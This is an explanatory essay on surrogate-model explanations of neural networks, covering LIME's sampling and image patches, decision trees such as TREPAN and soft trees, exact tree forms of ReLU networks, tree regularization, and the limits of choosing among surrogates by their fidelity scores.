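Most random alterations break patterns that hold throughout the real data. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and adding independent noise to each pixel disrupts this similarity. The same happens with tabular data, because LIME samples each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two features may be highly correlated in the data but uncorrelated in the samples. Suppose a dataset has ten pairs of features, and in real records both features in a pair are always in the same quartile. Only about one in a million of LIME's samples would have matching quartiles in all ten pairs.

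A surrogate fitted to samples that vary each feature independently may accurately describe behaviour that never occurs on real data. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, and a network computes $100x_1 - 97x_2$. A surrogate fitted to independent noise will have coefficients of 100 and −97, which look like two strong, opposing influences. On real data, however, the output rises by only 3 when both features rise by 1. Fitting a surrogate only to real data could not distinguish this network from one that computes $3x_1$.

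Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, make the same argument against normally distributed neighbourhoods. They note that networks can be unstable away from their training data, and that fitting this noisy behaviour may make a surrogate less accurate on realistic inputs. Whether this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Someone studying a network's security needs to know how it responds to inputs that would never occur naturally, because an attacker can send them.

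### Patches instead of pixels

For images, LIME reduces the number of features by treating each patch of pixels as one feature. It either leaves a patch visible or paints over it, by default with the patch's average colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of 60 patches per image. A linear surrogate then has 61 coefficients instead of 150,529, so 1,000 samples are plenty. The 1,770 pairs of patches are also few enough to add as terms if necessary.

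However, the samples are still far from the original, because a typical one is missing about half its patches. The near-zero weights that Tan and colleagues found came from combining a kernel width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance. LIME's default for images is cosine distance, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula then gives the following weight to a sample with a share $t$ of its patches missing:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - t}\bigr)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

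A sample with half its patches missing has a weight of about 0.50. With 60 patches, nearly two thirds of samples have a weight between 0.42 and 0.59. The weights stay well above zero at this setting, but the surrogate is fitted mostly to pictures with about half their patches missing.

For equal weights and many samples, Garreau and Mardaoui derived a simple formula for the coefficient of patch $j$:

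$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{patch } j \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

This equals the average change in the output when patch $j$ appears, with every other patch visible half the time. They applied the formula to a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If LIME paints missing patches black and the shape spans $p$ patches, the detector outputs 1 only when all $p$ are visible, so each of them gets a coefficient of $1/2^{p-1}$. Under the same assumptions, the surrogate outputs $(p+1)/2^p$ for the intact picture and has an $R^2$ of $p/(2^p - 1)$.

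| Patches the shape spans | Coefficient of each | Surrogate's output for the intact picture (correct: 1) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Removing any one of the five patches from the intact picture would change the detector's output from 1 to 0, but the surrogate gives each one a coefficient of only 0.06. It identifies the right patches, because all the others get zero, but it greatly understates how much each one matters in the intact picture.

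The result also depends on where the patches begin and end. If even a small part of the shape falls into a second patch, the first patch's coefficient is halved. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues compared four ways of dividing images into patches and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly. Quickshift, LIME's default method, produced the worst match with the areas a person had marked.

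The coefficients also depend on the replacement colour. If the network is linear, a patch's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' weights, each multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its replacement. The default replacement is the patch's average colour, so a patch of uniform colour doesn't change and gets a coefficient of zero. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes LIME's greyed-out images as unrealistic and instead fills the gaps with content from a generative model. The samples then look more natural, but the coefficients also depend on the generated content.

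Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. The number of samples required by their proof increases as $d^7$, where $d$ is the number of patches, and exceeds $10^{40}$ for 60 patches at the default width. This bound is extremely loose, since 1,000 samples produced coefficients close to the predicted ones in their experiments on handwritten digits.

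They then tested real networks against a linear approximation, which uses the average gradient along the straight path from the painted-over picture to the original. For each image, they compared the approximation's five most important patches with LIME's, dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. On CIFAR-10, this overlap fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For three networks with 88 to 159 layers on larger photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random choice. Deeper networks seem less linear along this path, although the larger photographs may also have lowered the overlap.

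Grouping pixels makes the fit manageable, but the surrogate then describes only the effect of deleting parts of the picture. It can't represent slight changes to individual pixels, so it gives no information about the network's decision boundary in pixel space. It can't show, for example, how small a change would turn a photograph into an adversarial example.

### Fitting to real data

Fitting local surrogates to real inputs also avoids unnatural samples. MAPLE fits every surrogate to the same dataset, giving more weight to data points near the input being explained. But real data are limited, so a surrogate may fit the few points near its input and fail on others.

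Li and colleagues proved a bound on this failure. They measure error by

$$\mathrm{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x) - g_{x'}(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $x$ is a real input, $x'$ is a random point near it, and $g_{x'}$ is the surrogate fitted around $x'$. (The abbreviation stands for "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity", although a lower value means a better fit.) This measure tests surrogates only on real inputs. The bound states that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the error on the $m$ data points used for fitting, plus a term proportional to

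$$\rho \cdot \mathcal{R} \cdot \ln m$$

$\mathcal{R}$ measures how flexible the simple models are and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, ranging from 1 when they are all identical to $\sqrt{m}$ when they are completely separate.

In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers a share $q$ of the data, $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{q}$. Apart from the logarithm, the extra term then scales as $1/\sqrt{qm}$, where $qm$ is the number of data points in one neighbourhood. With 10,000 data points and neighbourhoods that cover 1% of them, $1/\sqrt{qm}$ is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. If each neighbourhood contains only its own point, it is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

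Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes trivial for images, because practical neighbourhoods barely overlap. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and two photographs typically differ by 0.2 at each value, so they are about 78 apart. For normally distributed neighbourhoods around them to overlap substantially, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 39 times the full pixel range.

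The bound is more useful for data with fewer features. On several small regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which $\rho$ grew only as about $m^{0.2}$ without a sharp rise in error. Wider neighbourhoods also usually narrowed the gap between error on the fitted data and error on new data, as the theory predicts. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so an individual surrogate can still be poor.

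### Fewer dimensions than pixels

A problem can be much easier than its number of features suggests, because real data don't vary freely in every direction. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates from distances between neighbouring images that ImageNet photographs occupy only about 26 to 43 dimensions. A linear surrogate with 43 features has 44 coefficients, and including all squares and pairwise products adds only 946 more.

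Sampling in pixel space loses this advantage. If the photographs around an input varied along 43 straight directions, only 0.03% of the squared length of random pixel noise would lie along them. To keep the advantage, a surrogate needs samples that follow the data, like those Vlassopoulos and colleagues generated with an autoencoder. It also needs features that a person can understand, but the directions in which photographs vary rarely have names.

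The network's curvature may also be concentrated in relatively few directions, such as the 200 shared directions that Fawzi and colleagues extracted. Covering all their squares and products takes 20,100 coefficients, far fewer than 11.3 billion, although each direction is itself a pattern over thousands of pixel values. Having many features can even help a linear model, as Hu and colleagues showed for the early phase of training.

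The number of features also doesn't predict how well a surrogate will do on ordinary tabular data. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, linear LIME did far better on Ames Housing than on California Housing, even though Ames Housing has ten times as many features. LIME's default of 5,000 samples is ample for either dataset, so a lack of samples is unlikely to explain the poor fit on California Housing.

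## Do decision trees and other readable models do better than a flat boundary?

Decision trees, additive models and nearest-neighbour classifiers are readable surrogates that can follow boundaries no hyperplane can. Some of them can exactly copy functions on which a linear model fails completely. But each also has simple functions that it can copy only by growing too large to read, or can't copy at all. An ordinary linear classifier is one such function for a decision tree.

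### What each kind of model can draw

| Model | Decision boundary | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | One hyperplane | One weight per feature |
| Decision tree | Sides of boxes, parallel to the axes | One path per prediction, or every path for the whole model |
| Rule list | Sides of boxes, parallel to the axes | Every rule down to the first that applies |
| Additive model | A surface that can curve, without interactions between features | One curve per feature |
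| Nearest neighbours | Flat pieces halfway between stored examples | The stored examples |
| Soft decision tree | Pieces of slanted hyperplanes | A full set of weights for every test |

An *additive model* replaces the weights of a linear model with curves:

$$g(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

An additive model, which sums one curve per feature, can copy the network that computes $|x_1| + \dots + |x_d| - 1$. With 20 features, the network's boundary has about a million faces, and 20 V-shaped curves describe it exactly. Additive models fail when the effect of one feature depends on another. For the California house prices, adding a curve for latitude to a curve for longitude would raise the predicted price around each expensive city, but also wherever the latitude of one such city meets the longitude of another. If the network's nonlinear part consists of products of independent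 features centred on zero, the best additive surrogate is no better than the best linear one.

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) builds an additive surrogate from *stumps*, which are trees with a single test. AdaBoost trains the stumps one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that the previous stump got wrong. A stump with an error rate of $e$ gets a voting weight of $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.39 if it is wrong 20% of the time and 0 if it is wrong half the time. Adding up all the stumps that test the same feature gives a step-shaped curve for that feature. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose stumps because rule sets become very long, and trees very deep, when they copy a complex model accurately. They cite a tree with hundreds of levels that was extracted from an image network. Their tool is for tabular data with two classes and a limited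 number of meaningful features.

A nearest-neighbour model gives each input the class of the most similar stored example. A person can check a single prediction by looking at one example, but understanding the whole model requires reading every stored example. The model also depends on similar inputs having the same class. This fails when the class is a bit string's parity, because changing one bit always changes the parity. A nearest-neighbour model that has stored every string except one will therefore get the missing one wrong.

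### Why trees grow

Each test in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the tree can follow a slanted boundary only in steps. Suppose two features range from 0 to 1 and the boundary is $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. A tree can divide the square into $k$ vertical strips and make one horizontal cut in each. This tree has $2k$ leaves and misclassifies $1/(4k)$ of the square, so an error of 1% requires 50 leaves and an error of 0.1% requires 500. With three features, the strips become columns on a $k$ by $k$ grid. With ten features and 25 strips per feature, there are $25^9$ columns, or about 3.8 trillion.

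A staircase of this kind may not be the best possible tree, but there is a simple case in which one can count the leaves of the best tree exactly. Suppose the features are $d$ yes-or-no votes, with $d$ odd, and the network outputs the majority. This is a linear classifier with equal weights. A tree reads one vote at a time and can safely stop only when one side has more than half of all $d$ votes. With three votes, it can stop after two if they agree, which gives two leaves. If they differ, it has to read the third, which gives four more. The votes are interchangeable, so the order of reading makes no difference, and the smallest tree that is always right has

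$$\binom{d+1}{(d+1)/2}$$

leaves.

| Votes | Weights in the linear classifier | Leaves in the smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | 11 | 924 |
| 21 | 21 | 705,432 |
| 101 | 101 | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

Accepting some errors doesn't help much. If all strings of 101 votes are equally likely, the best tree that reads at most five votes agrees with the majority on 57.5% of strings. Reading up to 21 votes raises this to about 65%, but such a tree can have two million leaves.

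Parity is harder still. A leaf that leaves even one bit untested contains equal numbers of odd and even strings, so it is right on exactly half of them. A tree with $s$ leaves therefore agrees with parity on at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2^{d+1}}$$

of all strings. With 20 bits and 1,000 leaves, that is 50.05%, while the best linear classifier reaches 58.8%. A flat boundary beats any tree of readable size on this function, though neither is of any use.

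Most programs build trees greedily, choosing one split at a time, so they can miss a smaller tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey solvers that search for provably optimal trees and rule lists instead. They report that general-purpose solvers of this type have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) shows that finding the smallest tree takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed. But better search can't shrink the trees for votes or parity, because the counts above already apply to the best possible tree.

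These examples are unfavourable to trees because every feature matters equally and is independent of the others. A small tree can do well if a few features dominate or if the features are strongly correlated, as they often are in real data.

### Growing a tree from queries

A tree-building program usually learns from a fixed dataset, which it divides again at every split. Few examples are left near the bottom, so the splits there are often poor. A surrogate tree doesn't have this problem, because the target network can label as many new inputs as necessary. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm uses the network in this way.

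1. Label the training examples with the network's classes and start with a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. TREPAN estimates this by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. Generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and query the network for their classes. In the experiments, each split used at least 1,000 examples.
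4. Choose the best split, and repeat until the leaves are nearly pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

TREPAN's splits can also test several conditions at once. An *m-of-n* split tests whether at least $m$ out of $n$ conditions hold. A single 51-of-101 split can compute the majority of 101 votes, which would take an ordinary tree about $4 \times 10^{29}$ leaves. In effect, TREPAN puts small linear classifiers with equal weights inside the tree.

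Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets, limiting each tree to 15 splits. The table includes C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Dataset | Features | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Splits in TREPAN's tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting records | 15 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |
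| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |

On the protein-coding task, C4.5 needed 155 splits for a less accurate tree. The extracted trees did well for their size, but the networks were also small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The selection procedure could even choose zero hidden units, which makes the network a linear classifier. Agreement between the trees and the networks was lower on the two datasets with more features. Craven and Shavlik also acknowledged that in some domains a faithful description may require a very large tree.

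TREPAN draws each feature separately when it generates inputs, so it can produce the same unrealistic combinations as LIME. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the data and sampled from it inputs that reach the leaf in question. They proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the greedy procedure would build with unlimited data.

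That theorem guarantees a stable tree, which may still copy the network poorly. For example, if a network computes the parity of two bits out of 100, a tree with four leaves can copy it exactly, but no first split on a single bit improves the fit, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for making one. In practice, the trees did become more stable with more samples. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk, an average of 52% of the nodes matched between any two trees at 2,000 samples per split, and 67% at 20,000. An older method reached only 25% at the larger sample size.

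Their trees copied three small classification networks with F1 scores of 0.842, 0.956 and 0.997. (F1 measures agreement by balancing missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The lowest score was on the dataset with the fewest features, nine, which also had only 97 examples. The type of model being copied also matters a lot. In predicting students' grades, the tree's mean squared error was 0.40 when it copied a random forest and 4.27 when it copied a neural network trained on the same data. A random forest consists of trees, so a tree would be expected to copy it more easily.

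Bastani and colleagues also compared their trees with rule lists and decision sets (unordered collections of rules) as approximations of two models, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Their 31-node trees were substantially more faithful to these models. The program for decision sets could not handle the 384 features of the diabetes data. Rule lists and decision sets also needed numerical features sorted into bins, which turned the controller's four features into 28 and may have caused overfitting.

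### Soft trees with slanted splits

Instead of many small steps, a tree can use slanted splits. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave every node $i$ a full set of weights $w_i$, one for each feature. An input $x$ goes right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $b_i$ is a constant and $\beta$ controls how abrupt the split is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree's output comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. As in a neural decision tree, the splits are smooth, so gradient descent can train the whole tree at once.

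Frosst and Hinton trained these trees with and without the help of a neural network.

| Dataset | Soft tree trained on the data alone | Soft tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Letter (capital letters) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Connect 4 positions | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |

Using the network's outputs closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth of it on Letter, where the target was a group of networks. Letter has 16 features and MNIST has 784, so the number of features can't explain why the tree did so much worse on Letter.

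These accuracies also limit how often the tree and network can have agreed. By the same reasoning as for linear surrogates, the tree agreed with the network on at most 97.6% of the MNIST images, and with the group of networks on at most 85.1% of the letters. For MNIST, Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a blend of the network's outputs and the true labels, so it was not purely a copy of the network.

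The MNIST tree has eight levels of splits, which makes 255 nodes. Each node is a linear classifier on all 784 features, so the tree has about 200,000 weights in total. Explaining one prediction takes eight nodes and 6,272 weights, which a person can view as eight small images. Some splits are easy to interpret. One node near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. The first split for Connect 4 separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But reading the whole MNIST tree still means reading 255 linear classifiers.

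These methods were developed when networks were much smaller. In *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), Dao and Lee list both tree and rule surrogates as hard to scale, because deep networks lead to complex trees and hard-to-track rules. In more recent tests in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ordinary trees still failed to match deeper networks, even near a single input.

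### The exact tree inside a ReLU network

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every feedforward ReLU network there is a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method for constructing it. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular unit is on, each path corresponds to one on-off pattern, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that pattern.

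In Knauth's toy network, the first three tests check which units in the first layer are on. For the input (2, 1), the results turn the second layer's units into two tests on the original features. The first is whether $x_1 + 4x_2 + 7$ is positive, which it is, and the second is whether $x_1$ is less than 1.25, which it is not. The path ends at a leaf with the familiar formula $x_1 + 4x_2 + 2$. Other answers in the first layer lead to different tests in the second, so the tree needs separate branches for them.

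Five units can have at most 32 on-off patterns, so this tree is manageable. The network that adds up the absolute values of 20 features has only 40 units, but its tree has 1,048,576 leaves. A program can leave out the many patterns that never occur in a trained network, but *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* still describes finding and storing all the pieces as a challenge. The conversion is more practical for small networks, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies it to networks used as controllers.

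Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same relationship in the opposite direction. They show that $M$ units can represent a tree with slanted splits and $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share weights. A network is therefore a compressed form of its tree, and writing out the whole tree loses that compression.

### When does a small tree exist?

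Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when a shallow tree can come close to a given classifier. They first fix a class of simple tests, such as all hyperplanes or all thresholds on single features, and allow the tree to use any test from that class. "Simple" has a technical meaning here: the class must have a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many different labellings its members can produce. Bressan and colleagues proved that exactly one of the following holds for any classifier:

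- For some distribution of inputs, no tree can get arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula based on the accuracy alone limits how deep they have to be.
- There is a single depth that is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

For simple tests, the theorem rules out cases in between, such as classifiers whose trees get slowly deeper as the required accuracy rises.

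A classifier that outputs "yes" inside a ball of radius 1 and "no" outside illustrates all three cases. If the tree can only test the last feature, it can't distinguish points that differ only in the other features, so it fails on some distributions. If it can use any hyperplane, it can approximate the ball as closely as we like. But flat pieces fit a curved surface badly, so the tree should need more of them if the inputs are concentrated closer to the surface.

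In the third case, a gap, or *margin*, around the ball contains no inputs. The surface of a solid with flat faces can then fit inside the gap, and a tree that checks an input against each face in turn makes no errors. In two dimensions, with a margin of 0.1, an octagon is enough.

The constant depth can be enormous when there are many features. Each face of the solid can cut off only a small cap of the outer sphere, and together these caps have to cover it. For a margin $\mu$ and $d$ features, this requires at least

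$$2\left(\frac{1+\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\mu)^2 - 1}}\right)^{d-1}$$

faces. With a margin of 0.1, that is about 5,300 faces for ten features and 34 million for 20. An additive model needs only one curve per feature, $x_j^2$, and no margin.

The proof of the theorem also suggests that the trees may be large. Suppose that, under any distribution, some tree of depth $k$ does slightly better than chance, with an error of at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$. Then we can draw such trees at random so that, for every input, a random tree is right with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. A majority vote over enough of these trees is right almost everywhere. We can turn the vote into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The final depth is $k$ times the number of voters, which does not depend on the required accuracy.

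In a related theorem for arbitrary tests, Bressan and colleagues show that a depth of

$$\frac{k}{2\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. With $k = 3$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is several hundred levels. A smaller tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

Bressan and colleagues deliberately leave open how to find these trees. The answer depends partly on whether one can see inside the network. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning even a rule list with $k$ outcomes through queries alone takes a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to $k$ times the number of features. For ten outcomes and a photograph with 150,528 features, that product is about 1.5 million.

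*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives an algorithm that uses a network's weights and internal activations to recover a decision tree in polynomial time. The result assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the network in effect already computes a small tree on yes-or-no features. It also assumes that each partial path through the tree, such as "over 75 and a smoker", corresponds to a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on deep networks trained to imitate a tree and extracted trees from them, but notes that many networks learn functions that no small tree can represent.

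### Training the network to suit the tree

Instead of looking for a tree that fits a finished network, one can train the network so that a small tree will fit it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, call this *tree regularization*. During training, they minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \Omega(W)$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights. To compute $\Omega(W)$, they fit a decision tree to the network's current predictions and take the average number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the network loses by having a complicated boundary. Gradient descent can't use $\Omega$ directly, because small changes in the weights can make the tree change abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to predict $\Omega$ from the weights.

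They applied tree regularization to recurrent networks, which read a series of measurements step by step. The tasks included predicting outcomes for patients with sepsis from 35 vital signs and laboratory results, and outcomes of HIV treatment from 40 features. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Among networks whose trees had equally short paths, tree regularization usually gave a higher AUC than standard penalties on the weights. For sepsis, the gain was 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 2 to 10. The tree-regularized networks also usually did better than decision trees trained directly on the data.

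Shorter paths still reduce accuracy. To reach an AUC of 0.88 in predicting which sepsis patients would need a ventilator, the regularized network required a tree with an average path of 60 tests. Combining the network with a simpler model reduced this to 28. For predicting whether HIV patients would keep to their treatment, every method did poorly at path lengths below about 19. Each training pass through a set of speech recordings also took 3,977 seconds instead of 2,116, although updating the second network less often removed most of the difference.

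Even after this training, the trees copied their networks imperfectly, agreeing with them on 81% to 93% of test cases in the medical tasks. Agreement was lowest for the tree that predicted deaths in hospital. That tree also puzzled the sepsis specialist who examined it, because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying. The specialist found the ventilator tree sensible, since it relied on measures of breathing. When training was repeated on artificial data with strong regularization, seven out of ten runs gave exactly the same tree.

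A longer version of the work, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), acknowledges that there may be no tree that reaches 95% agreement and is small enough to follow by hand. It proposes dividing the inputs into groups that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and cardiac intensive care, and fitting a separate tree to each. The penalty applies only to the group whose tree has the longest average path, so the network can't make one group's tree simple at the expense of another's.

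## Why not try many kinds of surrogate and keep the best?

Each family of readable models fits some networks well and fails on others, so one could fit surrogates from every family and keep the one with the highest fidelity. This search would take too much computing for some networks, but it is feasible for many. Two more serious problems would remain even with unlimited computing. The highest fidelity score doesn't identify a single correct explanation, and it means little until someone decides which inputs the surrogate has to match.

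### What the search costs

Suppose someone wants local surrogates for 10,000 inputs and tries six families of model at five levels of complexity, with four neighbourhood widths and three ways of drawing samples. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 fits per input, or 3.6 million in total. At a tenth of a second per fit, the whole search takes 100 hours on one processor core, or an hour on 100 cores.

Querying the network can cost more than fitting the surrogates. Each of the 4 × 3 = 12 neighbourhoods needs its own samples, but all families and complexity levels can share them. At 5,000 queries per neighbourhood, the search needs 60,000 queries per input and 600 million in total. Without sharing, it would need 18 billion. The table shows the resulting time and cost for four kinds of target, using speeds and prices assumed for illustration.

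| Target | Assumed speed or price | One input | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for tabular data | 1 million queries per second | Under 0.1 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Image classifier on one graphics processor | 2,000 queries per second | 30 seconds | 3.5 days |
| Clinical model behind a rate-limited interface | 10 queries per second | 100 minutes | 1.9 years |
| Large language model, 1,000 tokens per query | $1 per million tokens | $60 | $600,000 |

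The full search is easy for the first target and feasible for the second. It is impractical for the other two, though someone could still run it for one disputed decision. A global surrogate takes even less computation, at 90 fits, because one copy serves all inputs and there is no neighbourhood width to choose.

There are also ways to save time. In *Why Should I Choose You?*, Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) built AutoXAI, a program that searches automatically for a suitable explanation method and its settings. They borrowed shortcuts from automated machine learning, such as testing candidates on fewer examples or abandoning weak ones early, and report that these reduced computing time considerably. ILLUME, the method in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), uses one model to generate an explanation for any input, so it is trained once instead of 10,000 times.

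### No family suits every network

An additive model exactly fits the network that sums absolute values, but its $R^2$ is 0 on parity. The number of features doesn't determine which of these functions a network computes. A search can find the additive model only if it includes additive models. The parity of 20 bits has a short, exact description, "count the ones and check whether the total is odd", but none of the usual families of surrogate can express it at a readable size. Even the best surrogate the search found would be inaccurate or too large to read.

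*Meta-learning* could shorten the search by predicting which family will do well. One would run the full search on many networks, record the winner for each, and train a model to predict the winner from simple measurements. Measurements of the dataset alone can't be enough. Two networks that take the same 20 bits may compute majority and parity, and a linear classifier copies the first exactly and the second barely better than chance. The predictor also needs measurements of the network itself, and some of these are cheap. For any additive function of two features,

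$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0$$

because each feature's contribution cancels. For $|x_1| + |x_2| - 1$, the four terms give 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, and for parity they give 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Four queries are therefore enough to rule out an exact additive surrogate for parity. A result of zero is weaker evidence, since the features might interact elsewhere.

A meta-learner also needs past networks that resemble the new one. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, linear surrogates did well on the Diabetes data and badly on California Housing, and a meta-learner would need many such results to learn to predict the difference. *PnPXAI* (2025) uses a fixed table instead of learned predictions. It detects the network's architecture and the type of data, keeps the explanation methods that can handle both, and tunes their settings. This removes methods that can't run, but the remaining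 methods may still fit badly.

Even if the search includes every family of surrogate, it isn't obvious how to rank them. A larger surrogate can usually fit better, so the search has to limit complexity, but Renftle and colleagues point out that there is no universal measure of it. People often measure a tree by its longest path and a linear model by its number of coefficients. Whether a path of ten tests is simpler than ten coefficients depends on the reader and the task. AutoXAI lets users set weights for several qualities, including faithfulness, stability and brevity, and then optimises the combined score. Users with different preferences may therefore get different explanations of the same network.

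### Why the winning score is too high

The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose all 360 surrogates really agree with the network on 80% of inputs, and someone tests each on its own random sample of 200 inputs. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, and the highest will typically be about 88%. With 5,000 test inputs each, the highest will be just under 82%. The effect is smaller if all surrogates are tested on the same inputs, because their scores then tend to be too high or too low together.

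The standard remedy is to split the samples three ways. Of 5,000 samples, one might use 3,000 to fit the surrogates, 1,000 to choose the winner and 1,000 to score it. The last 1,000 had no influence on the choice, so the score is unbiased. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommend such a split and note that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME don't use one. The split is easy with artificial samples because the network can label as many as necessary. An auditor with only 200 real patient records has a harder choice, since any record held back for scoring can't be used for fitting.

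Scores on new data can also show that a surrogate is too complex. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) fits a separate decision tree for each label in datasets where an example can have several labels. On the Emotions dataset, the trees' AUC fell from 0.858 with about three features per label to 0.764 with about 20. The paper's own method, FLEX, improves steadily with more features and reaches 0.969, but that score comes from the examples used to fit it, while the trees were scored on new ones. A search that ranked both scores together would favour FLEX unfairly.

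Holding back samples doesn't help if the search also chooses the neighbourhood by its score. Around $x = 1$, the best linear fit to $x^2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.94 within a radius of 1 and 0.38 within a radius of 5. A search over both radii will always choose the smaller one, and the score of 0.94 will hold up on fresh samples from that neighbourhood. But the surrogate was fitted only to inputs within a radius of 1, so it is the wrong one for someone who needs to know what happens at a distance of 4.

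### Equally faithful surrogates can disagree

If two features always have equal values in the data, the surrogates $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ make identical predictions there, even though one gives all the weight to the first feature and the other to the second. Any fidelity measure computed on that data will therefore give both the same score. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) makes the general point that queries constrain a copy only on the examples queried.

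Near-ties are common across machine learning. Many models can predict about equally well but use the features differently, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) stresses that this effect is not rare, partly because noise in the data makes such models harder to tell apart.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much a surrogate tree can change by chance alone. They trained a random forest on artificial data with five features, then extracted 100 trees from it, drawing new samples each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs whether the limit was 10,000, 100,000 or a million samples per split, but all 100 trees had the same structure only at the limit of a million. At the lower limits, repeating the extraction could produce an equally faithful tree with a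 different structure, and so a different explanation of the same model.

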